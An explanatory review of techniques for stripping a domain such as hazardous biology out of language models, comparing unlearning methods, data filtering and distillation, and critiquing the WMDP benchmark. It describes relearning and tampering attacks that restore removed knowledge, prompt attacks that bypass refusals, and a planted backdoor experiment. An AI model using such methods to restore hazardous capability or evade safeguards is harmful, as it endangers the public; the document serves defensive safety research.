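# Removing a Whole Domain from a Language Model: Unlearning, Retraining, Distillation or Pretraining Filtering

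## What are the ways to remove a whole domain from a language model?

Removing a domain from a language model means producing a model that lacks one body of knowledge or capability, called the target domain, and keeps the rest. The target domain might be medicine or dual-use virology (knowledge that serves legitimate research but can also serve people who want to cause harm). A developer can train a finished model further to suppress the knowledge, or train a model on data that excludes the relevant text. A developer can also suppress the knowledge and then train a new network to learn from the resulting model, or return to a copy of the model saved earlier in training and continue on cleaner data.

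A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. In pretraining, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples and adjust the weights to reduce its prediction errors. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Fine-tuning trains the resulting model further on a smaller, more specific dataset. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at some point in training. Distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights and lets people use the model through an interface.

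Developers usually guard against misuse by training the model to refuse harmful questions, but this is weaker than removal. The knowledge stays in the model, and users keep finding prompts that get around the refusals. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue for removal in *The WMDP Benchmark* because a successful attack cannot extract knowledge the model doesn't have. Their argument is strongest for open-weight models, since developers cannot recall the weights after release and anyone with a copy can fine-tune it. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed safeguards on such models.

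### Two goals under one name

Researchers call the training-down of knowledge "unlearning", and the word covers two different aims. The older one comes from privacy law. Someone asks a company to delete her records, and the company then has to remove the influence of those records from any model that learned from them. Let $D$ be the training data, $F$ the part to forget and $R$ everything else in $D$. Training involves chance, so retraining on $R$ gives a probability distribution over possible models, which one can write $\mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)$. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, define exact unlearning as a procedure whose output $\Theta'$ has that same distribution:

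$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta') = \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R).$$

Hardly any method achieves this for a large model, so most work accepts an approximate version, in which the distance between the two distributions stays below a chosen tolerance. One common form borrows from differential privacy. For every set $S$ of possible outcomes it requires

$$\Pr[\Theta' \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\Theta_R \in S] + \delta,$$

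and the same with the two models swapped. Small values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean that an observer could barely tell the unlearned model from the retrained one. However one measures the distance, the standard of comparison is a model retrained without $F$.

The other aim is to remove a capability. A developer who wants a model to be useless for bioweapons work does not care which documents taught it virology. In the version of the problem described in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025), the developer supplies a forget set, with examples of what the model should lose, and a retain set, with examples of what it should keep. Neither set has to be part of the training data. The method has to generalise from these samples to the rest of the domain.

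The two aims can require different changes to a model. Yoon and colleagues imagine a model that learned from unauthorised worked solutions in mathematics and later has to unlearn them. Under the privacy goal, the model may still solve hard problems, provided that a model retrained without those solutions could solve them too. If the goal were to remove mathematical ability, the model would have to lose the skill regardless of how it was learned. Similarly, deleting one virology paper may satisfy its author but leave the model's knowledge of virology intact, because thousands of other papers contain the same information.

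It is also unclear where a capability ends. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must forget bomb-making should lose only the step-by-step instructions or the relevant chemistry as well, and the training data gives no way to decide. For this reason, they would reserve "unlearning" for the privacy goal and use words such as "suppression" for the capability goal. They also raise the practical concern that a low score on forget-set questions cannot show that a model resembles a retrained one, since a model that refuses every question gets the same low score. Most of the safety literature still uses "unlearning" for both goals. Removing a whole domain falls almost entirely under the capability goal.

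### What each option needs

Post-hoc unlearning trains a finished model further to suppress the target domain. It needs little labelled data, which in Lee and colleagues' experiments came to less than 0.01% of the pretraining data. Pretraining filtering removes target-domain documents or tokens from the corpus before training starts (tokens are the words and fragments of words that a model processes). This requires labelling the entire corpus, in practice with an automatic classifier, and labelling mistakes are known as label noise. Unlearn-then-distill applies post-hoc unlearning first and then trains a new or partly randomised student model to imitate the unlearned one. The student can learn from unlabelled text, so this method also needs little labelled data, but it takes a lot of training compute. In a checkpoint rollback, the developer returns to weights from earlier in training and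 continues training from there on filtered data.

| Option | Weights needed | Training text needed | Labels needed | Compute | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc unlearning | Finished model | Forget and retain sets only | Small samples | Small part of a training run | The existing weights |
| Pretraining filtering | None | Whole corpus | Whole corpus | Full training run | What the network learns from |
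| Unlearn-then-distill | Finished model | Large unlabelled corpus | Small samples | Unlearning plus much of a training run | A new or partly randomised network takes over |
| Checkpoint rollback | Earlier checkpoint | Corpus for the remaining training | That part of the corpus | Remainder of the run | Everything learned after the checkpoint |

Someone who downloads an open-weight model usually has only the finished weights, so post-hoc unlearning is the obvious choice. The original developer can consider all four methods.

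### How to judge a removal

The natural comparison for a model with a domain removed is an oracle model, which a developer trains from scratch without the target data. Lee and colleagues treat it as the gold standard because it never acquired the capability. They could train oracles because the models in their language experiment had only 100 million parameters. At full scale, this comparison is mostly unavailable. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) calls complete retraining generally infeasible for large language models because of the volume of data and because outside auditors cannot access proprietary corpora.

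Researchers test whether a capability is really gone with a relearning attack, in which they fine-tune the model on target-domain data and measure how quickly the capability returns. Lee and colleagues run the attack at several learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights, and use the result of whichever attack recovers the most. This seems right, since a defender cannot choose the attacker's settings. Tamper resistance is the amount of fine-tuning, or other modification to the weights, needed to restore the removed capability.

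A claim of tamper resistance means little unless it states how large an attack the model withstood. Lee and colleagues' attacks on their language and arithmetic models ran for 500 steps, while those in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) ran for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. A model could withstand the shorter attack but not the longer one. O'Brien and colleagues also warn that attacks from different papers are hard to compare because models, data and settings vary.

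Collateral loss is the drop in capabilities that the model was meant to keep. Li and colleagues applied their unlearning method, CUT, to Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. CUT is the predecessor of the widely used RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which pushes a model's internal activations on forget text towards a random direction. The model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology fell from 65.5% to 29.3% (chance is 25%). Its accuracy on MMLU, a general exam in 57 subjects, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%.

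The removal was less clean than the average suggests, because heavy losses in two subjects can have little effect on an average over 57. Accuracy held up well in college biology and college computer science but dropped steeply in virology and computer security, and Li and colleagues concede that the method removed introductory knowledge they had wanted to keep. A test for collateral loss therefore needs to focus on the subjects nearest the target.

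### Three measures of target size

The best option may well depend on how much a developer wants to remove. That can be measured by the target's share of the training tokens, the number of documents that contain it, or the breadth of the capability. A target that is larger than another by one of these measures can be smaller by a different one.

Which of two domains is larger can depend on how size is measured. O'Brien and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of a corpus of about 410 million documents and 500 billion tokens. Their stricter filter removed 8.42% of the documents, or roughly 34.5 million. Lee and colleagues set out to remove Korean from a small model trained on one billion tokens of English and one billion of Korean. Korean is almost certainly the larger target by share of tokens, since it makes up half the corpus. It is far smaller by number of documents,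 because a billion tokens would make fewer than a million documents at the average length in O'Brien and colleagues' corpus, around 1,200 tokens. Korean is also the broader target, because people can discuss any subject in it, while the biology target covers a handful of specialised topics.

Another weakness of document counts is that they depend on the filter. O'Brien and colleagues' stricter filter flags any document with at least two terms from a list of 6,178. In their tests it caught about 98% of the target documents, but only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged belonged to the target domain. The test sets had a different mix of text from the web, so one cannot use these figures to cut the 8.42% in half. For the last phase of training, they also tried adding a second stage in which a classifier reviewed the flagged documents. This reduced the share removed from 9.36% to 4.96%, although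 the target domain was the same. The 8.42% is best read as the share of text the filter removed, which is probably a good deal more than it needed to remove.

Counting documents can also miss most of the target. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes how GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up basic French even though its training documents were in English, with only occasional French phrases. A count of French documents would have been close to zero.

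Breadth has no unit, so researchers describe it by naming subjects. The neighbouring subject they choose to keep matters as much as the one they choose to remove. For example, Rathi and Radford try to remove medicine while keeping biology, which is harder than removing medicine while keeping law.

Each measure seems to affect a different part of the decision. The share of tokens determines how much text a perfect filter would discard. The spread over documents affects how much harmless text is also lost if the filter removes whole documents. Breadth probably matters most for post-hoc unlearning, where a small forget set has to represent the whole domain. The published experiments do not separate these effects. They removed Korean from a model with 100 million parameters, medicine from models with up to 1.8 billion, and biological threats from models with 6.9 billion. The corpora and tests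 also differed, so comparing the experiments cannot isolate the effect of size.

### The WMDP benchmark

Much of the evidence on removing hazardous knowledge comes from one test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. Li and colleagues built it from four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. One version of their paper lists 4,157 questions, while later work such as *Exploration Hacking* (2026) uses 3,668. Subject experts wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

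The questions are proxies because a public list of real weapons knowledge would be dangerous. They cover precursors, neighbours and components of the hazardous material, such as how researchers reconstruct viruses from genetic sequences, rather than recipes for particular pathogens. Li and colleagues also held back 122 biology questions they judged too sensitive to publish. Models scored about the same on these as on the public set, both before and after unlearning, which is fair evidence that the public questions track more dangerous knowledge. But the scores only measure factual recall in a multiple-choice format. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a high score does not make a model dangerous, since the model may be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps.

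The multiple-choice format lets models guess many answers from the options alone. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part, compared with 25% for random guessing. When they gave three language models the answer options without the questions, the models still got between 50% and 55% right. All three answered the same 405 questions correctly this way, nearly a third of the total. O'Brien and colleagues removed those questions and kept the remaining 868 as a more robust version. They also made a version that hides the list of options and compares the probability the model assigns to each answer on its own.

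So a model that hasn't learned biology should score well above 25% on the original biology questions. O'Brien and colleagues' strictly filtered model, which had seen very little of the relevant text, scored 39.9% on the full set and 34.7% on the robust one. Zephyr-7B's 29.3% after unlearning is oddly low, since a test-taker with no knowledge of biology could score higher by using only the length of the answers. The models and versions of the test differ, so the comparison is loose. But it fits Yoon and colleagues' view that methods that distort a model's activations make it unreliable on a certain kind of input, rather than making it resemble a model that never learned the subject.

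## What happens to post-hoc unlearning as the target grows?

As the target grows, post-hoc unlearning tends to damage more of what the model should keep. Most of the experiments showing this removed a few invented people or at most a thousand facts, so they are weak evidence about removing a whole domain such as virology. Researchers working on real domains usually remove one hazardous subject and measure the damage to related subjects, without varying the size of the target. Both kinds of result depend on the unlearning method, because the methods change a model in quite different ways.

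### How the main methods work

Most methods fine-tune the finished model to minimise a sum of two terms. Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, give the general form as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta; D_r).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $D_f$ for the forget set and $D_r$ for the retain set. The forget term shrinks as the model loses the target knowledge. The retain term grows as the model drifts from its original behaviour on everything else. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

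The retain set is only a sample, since developers often cannot get or store everything the model should keep. In *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), the retain set combines harmless text close to the target, such as ordinary academic writing, with general text from Wikipedia. It does not directly protect subjects that neither kind of text covers.

Gradient difference is the simplest method. Ordinary training raises the probability $p_\theta(x)$ that the model gives to a training text $x$. Gradient ascent reverses this on the forget set, and gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set:

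$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GD}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_f}\big[\log p_\theta(x)\big] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_r}\big[\log p_\theta(x)\big].$$

Because $\log p_\theta(x)$ has no lower limit, training can go on lowering it long after the model has unlearned the text, and the damage then spreads beyond the forget set. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is a common fix. It multiplies each text's gradient by $2\sigma(\beta r)$, where $r = \log\big(p_\theta(x)/p_{\theta_0}(x)\big)$ is the log-ratio between the current model and the original one, $\theta_0$, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a positive constant. The multiplier starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0 as the text becomes less likely.

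Gradient ascent also penalizes the model for predicting text it should predict. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) shows that if the forget set is a random slice of the training data, a model retrained without that slice would do about as well on it as on any other test data, so pushing the score far below that level moves the model away from the retrained one. A domain is not a random slice, but some of the same problem probably applies, because a virology paper consists largely of ordinary English and general biology, which a model retrained without virology would still predict quite well.

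Entropy maximisation gives the model something definite to do on forget text, which is to be as uncertain as possible. At each position $t$ the model assigns a probability to every token $v$ in its vocabulary $V$. The forget term is the negative of the average entropy of those predictions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_f}\Big[\tfrac{1}{|x|}\sum_t H_t\Big], \qquad H_t = -\sum_{v \in V} p_\theta(v \mid x_{<t}) \log p_\theta(v \mid x_{<t}).$$

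Entropy peaks at $\log |V|$, when all tokens are equally likely, so this term cannot fall without limit. But the end point is strange, because a model at maximum entropy cannot guess that "of" will follow "a new strain", which someone who knows no virology could do.

RMU works on the inside of the network. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer turns every token into a list of numbers, its activation. The developer picks one layer and draws a random direction $u$, which stays the same for the whole run. Training then moves the activations of forget text towards a point along $u$ and holds the activations of retain text where they were. If $h_\theta(x,t)$ is the activation at position $t$ and $c$ is a constant that sets the distance, the loss is

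$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_f}\Big[\tfrac{1}{|x|}\sum_t \big\lVert h_\theta(x,t) - c\,u \big\rVert^2\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_r}\Big[\tfrac{1}{|x|}\sum_t \big\lVert h_\theta(x,t) - h_{\theta_0}(x,t) \big\rVert^2\Big].$$

Only the weights in a few layers change. The later layers receive activations they cannot use, so the model's answers are wrong or garbled.

Circuit breaking, also known as representation rerouting, has a retain term much like RMU's but no fixed destination for forget text. As Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, describe it, the method maps activations on unwanted topics to unrelated, orthogonal ones. The forget term penalises any remaining similarity to the original activation:

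$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_f}\big[\max\big(0,\; \cos(h_\theta(x),\, h_{\theta_0}(x))\big)\big].$$

Once the new activation is at a right angle to the old one, the term is zero and the push stops.

### A larger sample or a larger target

A forget set can grow because a developer collects more examples of the same domain or because the developer decides to remove more knowledge. In the first case, the extra examples better specify what to remove, but the amount of knowledge to remove stays the same.

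In *RapidUn*, Zhao, Lin and Zhao (2025) kept the target fixed and varied the number of forget examples. They planted a backdoor in Llama-3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, so that certain trigger phrases made it reply with science-fiction nonsense. Raising the number of forget examples from 10 to 80 removed the backdoor more thoroughly, and the model still predicted clean text about as well as before. A backdoor is much narrower than a domain, but the result shows that using more forget examples need not do more damage to the model.

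Sampling a real domain well is harder. *SHRED* (2026) searches the texts that researchers use as the forget set for keywords from the correct WMDP answers. At least one keyword appeared for 92.9% of the biology answers but for only 46.1% of the cybersecurity answers, and many of the matches were coincidences. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) reports that the biology forget set includes the papers from which the question writers worked. This partly explains the better coverage in biology. A developer removing a real domain would not know which papers an attacker's questions will come from, so the biology scores probably overstate how well unlearning works.

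The content of the forget examples can matter as much as their number. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) compares two forget sets of 236 examples each on Qwen3.5-27B. One covered only the target facts, and the other included supporting facts that help the model reach them. With all five methods tested, the second set produced deeper forgetting but did more harm to nearby knowledge. For NPO with a retain term, the forgetting score rose from 0.716 to 0.883 and the score for nearby knowledge fell from 0.924 to 0.891. The nearby-knowledge score fell most with plain gradient ascent, from 0.857 to 0.745. Because the sets were the same size, the extra harm must come from what they covered. This fits the idea that the breadth of a forget set does more damage than its size, though 236 examples are weak evidence for claims about a whole domain.

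### Experiments that enlarge the target

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) varied the share of knowledge to remove in *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember*. They taught LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images, the personal details of 20 fictitious people, then used five methods to unlearn 5% to 20% of the data, or roughly one to four people. With a larger share, the model forgot the target people more completely but also lost more about the others. Gradient difference preserved the most about the others. At 20%, the seven-billion-parameter version correctly answered 74.6% of direct questions about the remaining people after gradient difference, but only 50.5% after NPO.

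Surprisingly, forgetting improved as the target grew, probably because a larger forget set also meant more training. Kwon and colleagues' main runs made five passes through the data, and if the runs with smaller shares did the same, they had fewer update steps. Some of the damage at 20% would then come from longer training rather than from the larger target.

Longer training alone can do such damage. *Hierarchical Federated Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports on a model that unlearned some of the invented authors in TOFU, a standard test set. Between the first and fifth training pass, accuracy on the authors to be kept fell from 89.9% to 66.1%, although the target stayed the same. Accuracy on general facts about the world fell only from 81.9% to 79.9%. The paper describes accuracy on real authors as relatively stable, but it fell from 71.2% to 58.4%. In a separate comparison,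 larger forget sets reduced both general performance and accuracy on the authors to be kept.

The widest range of sizes is in *ZeroUnlearn* (2026), which tests the removal of 10 to 1,000 separate facts:

| Facts removed | Remaining recall of those facts (lower is better) | Specificity (higher is better) | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 20.6 | 13.10 |
| 50 | 0.4 | 14.9 | 13.06 |
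| 100 | 0.5 | 14.7 | 13.05 |
| 500 | 3.3 | 12.5 | 13.77 |
| 1,000 | 6.7 | 12.2 | 14.25 |

Specificity measures whether facts near the removed ones survive, and about two thirds of its decline had happened by 50 facts. Perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, stayed flat up to 100 facts and then rose. Removal also became less complete at the largest sizes. A second dataset, tested only up to 100 facts, showed no clear trend. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) also finds that general performance falls more when the forget set grows from 50 to 100 examples.

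A developer could respond to a larger target by raising the learning rate or giving the forget term more weight. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports that these changes lower accuracy on the forget set but often break the model. That result also comes from small sets of facts.

The effect has the same direction in all these experiments, but we cannot infer from them how large it would be for a whole domain. The largest target was 1,000 isolated facts, while O'Brien and colleagues' strict filter removed about 34.5 million documents from their corpus. Facts about invented authors are also unusually easy to separate from other knowledge because no other field depends on them, whereas immunology depends on a good deal of virology.

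Another measure of the target is the variety of the forget set. As variety increases, the damage seems to reach a limit. *Ready2Unlearn* (Duan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) added more and more digits to the forget set on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. Accuracy on the remaining digits fell at first and then levelled off.

Duan and colleagues found this plateau in small image models that they had trained in advance to make later unlearning easier. MNIST has only ten digits, so each digit added to the forget set leaves fewer that unlearning could damage, which could explain part of the levelling-off. They expect larger models to tolerate more variety, but they did not test this. Results on ten digits don't show that the harm from removing all of medicine would level off too.

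### Knowledge the model has seen often

Two targets with the same number of facts can differ greatly in how hard they are to remove. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) trained four small language models, with 20 to 210 million parameters, on 10,000 invented biographies in which one group of people appeared ten times as often as another. They then trained the models to unlearn the answers to questions about one group or the other, such as who employed each person.

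On the questions, unlearning looked equally successful for people the model had seen often and people it had seen less often. In the smallest model, accuracy fell below 20% for both groups. But when the model had to complete a biography, it recovered about 20 points more of the supposedly forgotten information for the people it had seen often.

Frequent knowledge was harder to remove than less frequent knowledge at all four model sizes, with both gradient ascent and a variant of NPO. Training the model to say "I don't know" showed no such difference because it removed almost nothing, and biography completion stayed above 98% for both kinds of knowledge. Larger models were also better at completing biographies after they had stopped answering the questions, so a question-and-answer test becomes more misleading as models grow.

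Krishnan and colleagues repeated the test with real facts in OLMo-7B, a model whose pretraining data are public. They compared common and rare facts, such as capital cities and book authors, in sets of 100. The common facts appeared at least 100 times as often in those data as the rare ones, and were again harder to unlearn.

Although the finding comes from one hundred capitals rather than a whole domain, it does bear on domains. The basic facts of a field appear in far more documents than its specialised results, so unlearning will probably leave more of the basics behind. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' admission that their method removed introductory virology they had wanted to keep, because they tested their model with questions, and Krishnan and colleagues' models also failed questions about facts they could still complete. A domain with a larger share of the training tokens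 is likely to repeat its core facts more often, which would make it harder to remove, apart from any effect of its breadth.

### Damage to neighbouring fields

Some loss in subjects close to the target is unavoidable. A model trained without virology would presumably do worse on immunology too. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026), a study of image classifiers, therefore counts a loss as collateral only if retraining without the target would have avoided it. Language-model studies mostly compare the unlearned model with the original, so their figures include both avoidable and unavoidable losses.

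Even in simple cases, unlearning does the most damage to what is most similar to the target. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) describes removing one class, aquarium fish, from a small image classifier. Several methods that removed it almost completely also reduced accuracy on the classes to be kept, particularly the four other kinds of fish.

Rinberg and colleagues looked for the same pattern around hazardous biology. They took 584 topics from the WMDP questions, listed the Wikipedia articles closest to each, and had a language model write roughly 353,000 multiple-choice questions from those articles. For influenza B, the nearest articles cover other influenza viruses, and articles a few hundred places down the list cover herd immunity and DNA sequencing. They then tested eight unlearned versions of Llama3-8B-Instruct, including versions made with gradient difference,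 RMU and circuit breaking.

All eight unlearning methods lost the most accuracy on topics close to the target, and nearly all recovered on more distant ones. Gradient difference was among the worst, with steep losses even on distant topics. Methods that lost more accuracy near the target also tended to lose more far from it. Yet the models did much better on questions about the closest neighbouring topics than on the WMDP questions. Unlearning had therefore removed too little knowledge of topics just outside the test and too much of topics further away. Enlarging the forget set to cover the neighbouring topics would probably increase the losses on distant ones.

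The pattern seems to depend more on the method than on the model. The ELM method gave nearly identical curves on four model families, although Rinberg and colleagues tested RMU on only two. The right answer is B or C in 82% of their questions. They argue that this bias cancels out because both models face the same questions, but that is true only if unlearning doesn't change a model's preference for certain letters. For example, a broken model that always chose C would score 44%.

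The usual check for collateral loss, the average score on MMLU, misses most of this. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reports that accuracy on the cybersecurity part of WMDP fell from 43.1% to 26.5%, while the MMLU average fell only from 58.9% to 58.1%. The method redirects activations as the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged, so it would not protect an open-weight model. Testing a single neighbouring subject can also mislead. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* lists college biology among the MMLU subjects closest to the WMDP targets, but in Li and colleagues' results, college biology held up while virology collapsed.

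Harmless questions can also fail because of the words around them. Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RA²*, asked unlearned models ordinary MMLU questions and then added material related to the hazardous domain, without changing the right answer. They compared RMU, a version of RMU with adversarial training (RMU-LAT) and their own method, RA². The scores are percentages, and guessing would give 25%:

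| MMLU question | RMU | RMU-LAT | RA² |
|---|---|---|---|
| On its own | 56.4 | 57.5 | 56.6 |
| With hazardous-domain content inserted | 51.5 | 46.5 | 55.7 |
| After a WMDP example | 29.4 | 24.6 | 43.0 |
| After a short harmful-sounding cue | 50.0 | 42.2 | 56.2 |

In one example, the RMU model correctly named chlorophyll as the pigment that makes plants green. When the same question followed a preface with words such as "biosecurity", it replied "This is a saaaa".

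Ling and colleagues attribute the drop to where RMU sends the activations. RMU pushes them in a random direction, which later layers cannot process properly, and it also moves the activations of harmless questions that mention the domain. RA² moves each forget activation towards the nearest activations that the model produces on retain text. An unmodified model might also score lower when an unrelated WMDP example comes first, so the prompt itself may cause part of the drop. But the same prompts lower RA²'s score by 13.6 points and RMU's by 27.0, which suggests that about half of RMU's loss comes from the method.

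This kind of damage should grow as the target gets broader. Few everyday questions contain a term from dual-use virology, but if the target were all of medicine, a question about insurance, sport or cooking could easily contain a word that sets off the same failure.

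## Why does unlearned knowledge come back under fine-tuning?

Unlearned knowledge comes back because most unlearning leaves it in the weights and only stops it from reaching the model's answers. Fine-tuning can then make it available again with much less training than learning the subject from scratch would take. The clearest evidence is an experiment by Lee and colleagues in which the knowledge returned quickly even though they had given unlearning better conditions than any developer would have.

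### Copying a model that never learned Korean

At best, training a model to give different outputs could make it answer exactly like an oracle, a model that never learned the unwanted domain. Lee and colleagues tested this best case on a small model trained on English and Korean. Their oracle had the same architecture but was trained only on English.

They trained the original model to copy the oracle's predictions on text in both languages. At each position, this reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the oracle's probabilities for the next token, $p_o$, and the model's own, $p_\theta$:

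$$\mathrm{KL}(p_o \,\|\, p_\theta) = \sum_{v \in V} p_o(v \mid x_{<t}) \log \frac{p_o(v \mid x_{<t})}{p_\theta(v \mid x_{<t})}.$$

The divergence is zero only when both models give every token the same probability. By the end of training it was close to zero, so the matched model predicted Korean about as badly as the oracle did. Lee and colleagues also trained a student with random initial weights to copy the same oracle on the same text, and its divergence approached zero too.

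They then fine-tuned the matched model, the fresh student and the oracle on Korean for 500 steps, or about eight million tokens. This was less than 1% of the Korean in the original model's training data. The matched model learned Korean quickly, while the fresh student and the oracle learned it much more slowly, at similar speeds. The gap appeared at all ten learning rates tested.

A second version used arithmetic and a model with 300 million parameters. The original model learned all four operations alongside ordinary English, while the oracle's training data had extra English in place of multiplication and division. Fine-tuning again lasted 500 steps, this time on about two million tokens, most of them English. The matched model regained multiplication and division much faster than the fresh student or the oracle learned them.

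The matched model and the fresh student copied the same predictions on the same text, and their outputs were nearly identical. They differed in their starting weights, so the matched model's head start must come from something that survived in its weights. Matching an oracle's behaviour, even almost perfectly, therefore does not show that a model has lost the capability. Better imitation of an oracle would not fix methods such as gradient difference either. The fresh student copied the behaviour without inheriting the head start, and unlearn-then-distill is based on this result.

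### Could general skills explain the speed?

Fast relearning does not prove that knowledge survived. Any trained language model learns a new subject faster than a random network does, because it already has general language skills such as parsing sentences and tracking a topic. Deeb and Roger (2024) criticize tests based on relearning speed for this reason in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, since the number of steps means little without a baseline. The oracle is the right baseline because it has these general skills but lacks knowledge of the target domain.

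A model's general skills can account for much of the knowledge that fine-tuning appears to recover. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, trained an image classifier on nine of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. They then froze the network and trained only a new final layer on all ten classes. It correctly labelled 45.1% of the pictures from the missing class, while guessing would give about 10%. They also unlearned that class from a classifier trained on all ten. Four methods cut accuracy on the class to about zero, but the same test raised it to between 70.2% and 83.4%. Only the part above 45.1% is evidence of leftover knowledge. A fifth method, SCRUB, scored 46.0% on the test, about the same as the network trained without the class.

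The Korean oracle is an imperfect control because the original model had trained on twice as many tokens and in two languages, so its general skills may have been better. Fine-tuning all the models on a language that none of them had seen would separate this advantage from leftover Korean. The arithmetic comparison is fairer, since the oracle and the original model each trained for 1,000 steps on about 100 million tokens. The matched model trained further while it copied the oracle, but leftover knowledge of multiplication still seems a much more likely explanation for the gap than a general benefit from the extra training.

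### How equal outputs can hide different weights

Yong and colleagues give a short proof that two models can produce the same outputs from different internal activations. Suppose the last layer multiplies an activation $h(x)$ by a matrix $W$, and some nonzero vector $z$ satisfies $Wz = 0$. Let $h_r$ be the activation in a retrained model, and build an unlearned model whose activation on every forget example is

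$$h_u(x) = h_r(x) + z.$$

Then $W h_u(x) = W h_r(x) + Wz = W h_r(x)$, so the outputs are identical. But anyone who can see the activations can detect the difference by picking a vector $w$ with $w^\top z \neq 0$.

The proof shows only that such models can exist. It suits image classifiers, where the last layer turns hundreds of numbers into scores for a few classes, so many choices of $z$ have no effect on the scores. A language model's vocabulary is usually much larger than its activations, so there may be no such $z$ at the last layer, and the difference would have to lie earlier in the network.

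Experiments suggest that real unlearning leaves differences of this kind. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) finds that unlearning methods for image classifiers mainly change the final layer and preserve the representations of forgotten classes below it. In language models, *Do LLMs Really Forget?* trains a small decoder on each layer's activations and uses it to recover supposedly forgotten content, including content from WMDP. The decoder's test questions were separate from its training questions, so it could not simply memorise the answers. The paper concludes that the knowledge remains in the activations and the model's output stage has become insensitive to it.

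### Do facts leave the weights?

Deeb and Roger define removal in terms of what the weights reveal. Take a question whose answer nobody could work out from other knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let $Y$ be the answer, $\theta$ the original weights and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. The information is gone if and only if the mutual information is zero:

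$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0.$$

If unlearning has fully removed a fact, the model's weights give no clue to it. Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with fine-tuning. They collect facts that can't be guessed from one another and make the model unlearn all of them. Then they fine-tune it on 628 of the facts and test it on 157 others. The fine-tuning facts don't reveal the test facts, so if accuracy on the test facts returns, the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

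The experiments used gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers to unlearn facts from Llama 3 8B. The model had learned these facts in pretraining, and they included historical dates and facts from a cleaned-up version of WMDP. After fine-tuning, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the accuracy of the original model given the same fine-tuning. Both scores include lucky guesses, so the share of knowledge recovered is somewhat lower than 88%, but clearly still most of the knowledge.

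These figures come from models that had lost at most 5% of their accuracy on the material they were meant to keep. To test whether stronger unlearning would remove the knowledge, Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU on the historical dates until that accuracy fell to 25%. Fine-tuning still brought back much of the forgotten material.

The results were different when Deeb and Roger taught the model random birthdays in a short extra round of fine-tuning and then made it unlearn them. After gradient difference or training on wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35%. Guessing on four-option questions would give at least 25%, so these methods may have removed most of the birthdays. RMU again left most of the knowledge recoverable. A model that had never learned the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same recovery fine-tuning, which confirms that the facts used in that fine-tuning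 revealed little about the ones tested.

This is only one dataset, but it is a reason to distrust tests on invented facts. Models learn virology or medicine in pretraining, where Deeb and Roger found unlearning least effective. Their method also cannot test a broad capability such as coding or Korean, because training on one part of it teaches some of the rest. Testing those capabilities requires an oracle for comparison.

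### How little fine-tuning it takes

Very little fine-tuning can be enough to restore hazardous knowledge. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and measured its accuracy on the biology part of WMDP. They then tried five attacks that change only the prompt and six that tamper with the model's activations or weights. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. The table gives WMDP accuracy in per cent for six of the methods. The last column gives the pre-attack score on MT-Bench, a test of long written answers scored from 0 to 1.

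| Model | After unlearning | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no unlearning | 70 | 75 | 71 | 0.78 |
| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 | 67 | 0.13 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 0.68 |
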